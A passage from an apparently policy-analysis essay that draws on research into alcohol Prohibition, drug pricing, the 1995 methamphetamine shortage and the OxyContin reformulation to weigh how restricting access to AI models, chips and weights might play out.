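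Like Toner, Sytsma would use the delay to build defences, but would also control the other things a person needs to cause harm with a model's help. Those inputs may stay scarce after the model becomes easy to get, much as Libya still lacked a working enrichment plant after buying Khan's designs.

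## Alcohol prohibition and drug control

Bans on alcohol or cocaine are more like a ban on a popular AI model than nuclear controls are, because they have to stop millions of ordinary buyers rather than a few governments. During Prohibition, from 1920 to 1933, the United States banned the manufacture and sale of alcohol, and it still bans many other drugs. These bans usually reduced consumption, but some led people to switch to stronger or more dangerous products.

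### How much Americans drank

Nobody kept full records of alcohol sales during Prohibition, because the sales were illegal. In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991), Miron and Zwiebel instead inferred consumption from statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime that tend to rise and fall with drinking, such as deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking causes, and arrests for drunkenness. They estimated that consumption fell to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level at first, then rose to 60–70% over the next several years.

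As with Instagram in China, these ratios directly estimate (1 + g) × s in the break-even test, though for the amount of alcohol rather than the number of drinkers, and both are below 1. The recovery could mean that the ban made people want alcohol more, but smugglers and illegal distillers also had time to get organised.

Alcohol consumption was virtually the same just after repeal as in the last years of Prohibition. Repeal should have removed any extra desire the ban had created, but it should also have made alcohol easier to get. Either both effects were small or they cancelled out. The Great Depression had also left people with less money for drink.

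Later work by the same economist casts doubt on the size of the original fall. Cirrhosis deaths are an uneven guide to drinking, because they fall soon after people stop drinking but can take years to rise after people start again. They had also begun to fall before 1920, so simply comparing deaths before and after the ban overstates Prohibition's effect. After allowing for other influences, *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) finds that Prohibition had a "modest and possibly even a positive effect" on drinking. Miron offers three possible explanations: drinkers cared little about price, the ban made alcohol more attractive, or prices did not rise much. He finds some support for the third.

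Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, then used state-level data to estimate that national Prohibition reduced cirrhosis deaths by about 10–20%. Earlier state bans had made little difference. The critics' claim holds only if drinking increased, and only the 1999 paper treats an increase as possible.

### Why illegal goods cost more

In 1986 Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman proposed a "risks and prices" model of the drug trade, in which sellers charge for the risks they take. In *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (2010), Caulkins and Reuter compare dealers to miners and deep-sea divers, who earn more than people doing similar work in safer places.

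Suppose a street dealer sells 1,000 grams a year, has a 20% chance of spending a year in prison, and would accept that year for $30,000. The risk costs the dealer 20% × $30,000 = $6,000 a year, or $6 a gram, which customers have to cover. A smuggler who faces the same risk but moves 100,000 grams needs to add only 6 cents a gram. Doubling the dealer's risk would raise the street price by $6 a gram, while doubling the smuggler's would raise it by only 6 cents.

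Caulkins and Reuter break down the retail price of cocaine in 1990 as follows:

| Part of the retail price | Share |
|---|---|
| Compensation for the risk of violence | 33% |
| Compensation for the risk of prison | 24% |
| Dealers' and other workers' time | about 16% |
| Importing | 12% |
| Seized drugs and property | 8–11% |
| Money laundering, packaging and storage | about 4–6% |
| Wholesale price in Colombia | 1% |

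Importing cocaine is expensive almost entirely because of risk. A courier would carry a kilogram of a legal product from Bogotá to Miami for less than $50, while smuggling adds about $13,500 to the price of a kilogram of cocaine.

Economists disagree about how much a price increase early in the supply chain raises the street price. Suppose border police push the import price of heroin from $50,000 to $75,000 a kilogram, and street dealers sell it for $500,000. If everyone along the chain passes on only the extra $25,000, the street price rises by 5%. But if dealers' costs depend on the value of their stock, for example because other criminals might steal it, the street price could rise by 50%.

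The model does not easily explain what later happened to cocaine prices. A cocaine seller was probably more than five times as likely to go to prison in 2005 as in 1985, yet cocaine cost only a quarter as much. Caulkins and Reuter still think the model works on average in the long run, but conclude that a ban with modest enforcement achieves most of the possible price increase. *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?* (Pollack and Reuter, 2014) also found little evidence that further increasing sellers' risks raises prices.

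Risk also helps explain why resold access to Claude costs less than the official price. The sellers' main risk is losing an account. In the earlier invented example, a reseller broke even at 10% of the API price. If Anthropic closed accounts halfway through the month, the break-even price would rise to 20%, which still leaves room for a large discount. Smugglers of AI chips risk prison and the loss of expensive goods, and they charge well above the official price, as the model predicts.

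### The methamphetamine shortage of 1995

In mid-1995 the US government disrupted the supply of the precursor chemicals that illegal laboratories used to make methamphetamine. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the drug's price tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, and methamphetamine use among people arrested fell by 55%. But they found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

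The price returned to its original level within four months. Purity, hospital admissions and arrests were close to their earlier levels within 18 months.

The price rise may not have been nationwide. Reuter and Caulkins (2003) point out in *Does precursor regulation make a difference?* that a national price series shows no increase in 1995. According to The New Republic's *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War*, Dobkin and Nicosia used data from California. National figures could easily miss a short regional shortage. Drug tests support the view that use fell in California. In San Diego, 41% of arrested men tested positive for methamphetamine in 1994 and 29% in 1996.

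Reuter and Caulkins also argue that the benefit depends on the whole period of reduced use, not just the lowest point. For example, if admissions fell by 50% at once and then recovered steadily over 18 months, the intervention would have prevented 4.5 months' worth of normal admissions.

The interruptions to heroin supply in Australia in 2000 and western Europe in 2010 were also temporary, according to *Analysis of the UK Government's 10-Year Drugs Strategy*. Producers can also move. When Mexico restricted imports of methamphetamine precursors, less of the drug reached the United States in 2007 and 2008, but small-scale American production then grew and some Mexican traffickers moved their operations to California, according to the US Department of Justice's *Methamphetamine*. The American Economic Association notes that drug-policy experts call this the "balloon" effect, because pressure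 in one place makes the problem bulge out in another.

Advanced AI chips are much harder to replace than methamphetamine ingredients, for which producers found new supplies within months.

### The iron law of prohibition

The "iron law of prohibition" is the claim that enforcement favours more concentrated products. Thornton (1991) argues in the Cato Institute's *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure* that avoiding detection is the largest cost of selling an illegal product. Strong drink is easier to hide because it takes up less room for the same amount of alcohol. If hiding any drink costs $1 a litre, this adds $20 to the cost of each litre of pure alcohol in beer (5% alcohol), but only $2.50 in whiskey (40% alcohol).

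Prices during Prohibition moved in the direction the law predicts. Beer rose by more than 700%, brandy by 433% and spirits by 270%, so the price of spirits relative to beer fell by more than half. Thornton concludes that Americans drank more spirits than before Prohibition, even though all alcohol cost more. The prices come from Irving Fisher, who used them to argue that Prohibition was working, so he had no reason to exaggerate the shift to spirits. But Miron doubts that anyone has reliable prices for the period, and he suggests that alcohol may not have become much more expensive, which conflicts with Fisher's figures.

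The methamphetamine shortage had the opposite effect, reducing purity by more than three-quarters. The two cases may differ because smugglers prefer a compact product, while dealers can stretch their stock by diluting it when a drug runs short. Caulkins and Reuter note that sudden shortages usually affect purity as well as the price per gram.

Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid much stronger than heroin, looks like a better example of the iron law because smugglers can hide many doses in a small package. But it is also cheaper to produce than heroin, as *Socioeconomic and psychosocial determinants of substance misuse* points out, so sellers would have had a reason to switch to it even if enforcement had stayed the same.

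The iron law could apply to smuggled AI chips. A server with Nvidia's B200s is probably about as hard to hide as one with weaker chips, but it provides far more computing power for the same risk. The law matters less for leaked weights, because once a large file is public, people can pass it on almost as easily as a small one.

### OxyContin and heroin

The clearest evidence that a restriction can move people to something more dangerous comes from a change to OxyContin, an opioid painkiller that releases its dose over 12 hours. People who misused it often crushed the pill to get the whole dose at once. In April 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, introduced a version that was hard to crush or dissolve, and in August it stopped supplying the old one to pharmacies.

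Misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014, while deaths involving heroin rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people. To test whether the 2010 reformulation of OxyContin had caused the increase, *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) compared states where OxyContin misuse had been common with states where it had been rare. Heroin deaths followed almost the same path in both groups before 2010, then rose most in the states where misuse had been most common.

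Each percentage-point fall in OxyContin misuse led to 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. Alpert and colleagues calculate that the new pill may explain up to 80% of the increase in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. The pill had no effect on total overdose deaths, because the rise in heroin deaths offset the fall in deaths from other opioids.

A 2016 review by Compton and others argued that the new pill was not a main cause of the rise in heroin use, because the rise had begun before 2010. Alpert and colleagues accept that there was a slight increase from 2007, but reply that it does not explain the sharp change in 2010. They also found that misuse of OxyContin predicted the later growth in heroin deaths, while misuse of painkillers in general did not, which makes other opioid policies of the time a less likely explanation. Evans, Lieber and Power reached a similar conclusion in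 *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, adding that "readily available substitutes" easily undo the benefits of such a reformulation.

Alpert told the American Economic Association that the reformulated OxyContin might still help later by deterring people from starting to misuse opioids. But Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of Oxycontin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, found that over a longer period the reformulation caused illegal drug markets to grow and change.

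This case shows that the break-even test is incomplete, because it counts the people who get a product but not the harm each of them does or suffers. MacCoun and Martin (2008), in *Drug Use and Drug Policy in a Prohibition Regime*, define the total harm from a drug as the number of users times the amount each uses times the harm per dose. If a restriction stops 1,000 people from misusing one drug, and 250 of them switch to another that is four times as deadly, the restriction saves no lives. Caulkins (2025), in a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, similarly warns that prohibitions often shrink a market but can make the remaining activity more harmful.

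In AI, the closest equivalent would be banning a hosted model and thereby pushing its users to open-weight models without safeguards or monitoring. Fewer people might have the strongest model, but no developer could monitor those who switched or cut off their access. The danger would increase only if the substitute were good enough for the harmful task. Heroin was easily good enough for people who misused OxyContin, but Kimi K3 was not good enough for the browser attacks that British and American testers tried in July 2026.

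### Whether bans make people want drugs more

These findings can all hold even if banning a drug doesn't make it more attractive. *Examining the Behavioral Assumptions of the National Drug Control Strategy* (MacCoun and Caulkins, 1997) lists the "forbidden fruit" effect, in which a ban adds to a drug's appeal, as one of seven ways drug laws might affect use. The others are fear of punishment, availability, price, stigma, informal social pressure and the symbolic importance of crossing a legal line. Robert MacCoun, a psychologist, had warned in *Drugs and the Law* (1993) that some effects of drug laws are unintended and counterproductive.

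*Estimating the Non-Price Effects of Legalization on Cannabis Consumption* (MacCoun, 2010) estimates that legalising cannabis might raise the number of people using it in a given month by about 35%, even if its price did not fall, with a plausible range of 5% to 50%. The estimate draws on a review of changes to cannabis laws in the Netherlands, Alaska and South Australia, and of changes to the drinking age. If forbidden fruit were the strongest effect, legalising a drug should reduce its use.

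If legalisation raised cannabis use by 35%, leaving aside any effect of price, the ban would have been holding use at about 74% (1 ÷ 1.35) of the legal level. MacCoun's range gives 67% to 95%. Some people may use cannabis because it is forbidden, but on these estimates the ban discourages more people than it attracts. MacCoun cautions that the evidence does not allow confident predictions, and that the largest increase, in the Netherlands, was temporary.

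Engs and Hanson (1988), in *Testing Reactance Theory*, surveyed 3,375 American university students after states had raised the legal drinking age. They found that 81% of underage students drank, compared with 75% of those old enough to buy alcohol. Heavy drinking was also more common among the underage students, at 24% against 15%. Engs and Hanson considered this support for reactance. But older students may drink less as they approach graduation, regardless of the law. The share of students who drank had also fallen during the years when the law changed.

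Supporters of legalisation think researchers underestimate the effect. In a review for the Independent Institute, Miron argues that the allure of forbidden drugs is probably strongest among short-sighted people, and that MacCoun and Reuter may give it too little weight. A Cato Institute paper says the effect apparently occurred among young people with marijuana, LSD and glue, but adds that the case for legalisation does not depend on this. Both could be right about some groups even if the ban does not increase use overall. The laboratory work on forbidden goods also found that some people react much more strongly than others.

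### Drugs, copied weights and cancelled accounts

People use up drugs, so a dealer has to find new stock and take a new risk for every sale, whereas someone who leaks a model's weights takes the risk once. If the leaker's expected penalty is worth $1 million and 100,000 people download the file, that comes to $10 per download, but nobody has to pay it because each downloader can copy the file from someone else. Heavy penalties might prevent a leak, but after one they can't keep the price high as they might with cocaine.

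API access resembles the drug trade more closely than public weights do, because customers need a continuous supply. But a developer can cut off a reseller by closing the account, which a government cannot do with heroin that a dealer has already bought. Repeated enforcement is therefore worthwhile for API access, even though it achieves little once weights are public.

Addiction is another important difference. Many people who misused OxyContin could not comfortably stop, which made them willing to accept a more dangerous substitute. A company may depend on an AI model to run its business, but it can often use an older or weaker one while it looks for a replacement.

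A better comparison for much of the demand for AI may be "Intellimine," a drug MacCoun and Martin imagined that improves people's thinking and has no other effects. They suggest that if such drugs became common, people would take them to stay competitive, and employers might come to see abstainers as slackers. Similarly, a software company may want a model because its competitors have it. Restriction does not create this pressure, since open release would also give competitors the model. But a company denied access to a model its rivals can use has more reason to look for a way to get it than it would if nobody had the model.

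The advice to act early applies more readily to AI. Caulkins and Reuter think enforcement is better at preventing a mass market than at shrinking one, though they admit this is hard to test with new drugs. A new model has few established resellers, and the Beijing experiment suggested that people make little effort to get something they have never used.

The conclusion that modest enforcement achieves most of the benefit is less safe to apply to AI. It fits harms that grow with total use, but a restricted AI model might let a single group cause a disaster. Suppose ten groups want a model for an attack and a restriction stops seven of them. If each group with the model has a 1% chance of success, the restriction cuts the chance of at least one successful attack from 9.6% to 3.0%. If each has a 50% chance, the restriction cuts it only from 99.9% to 87.5%.
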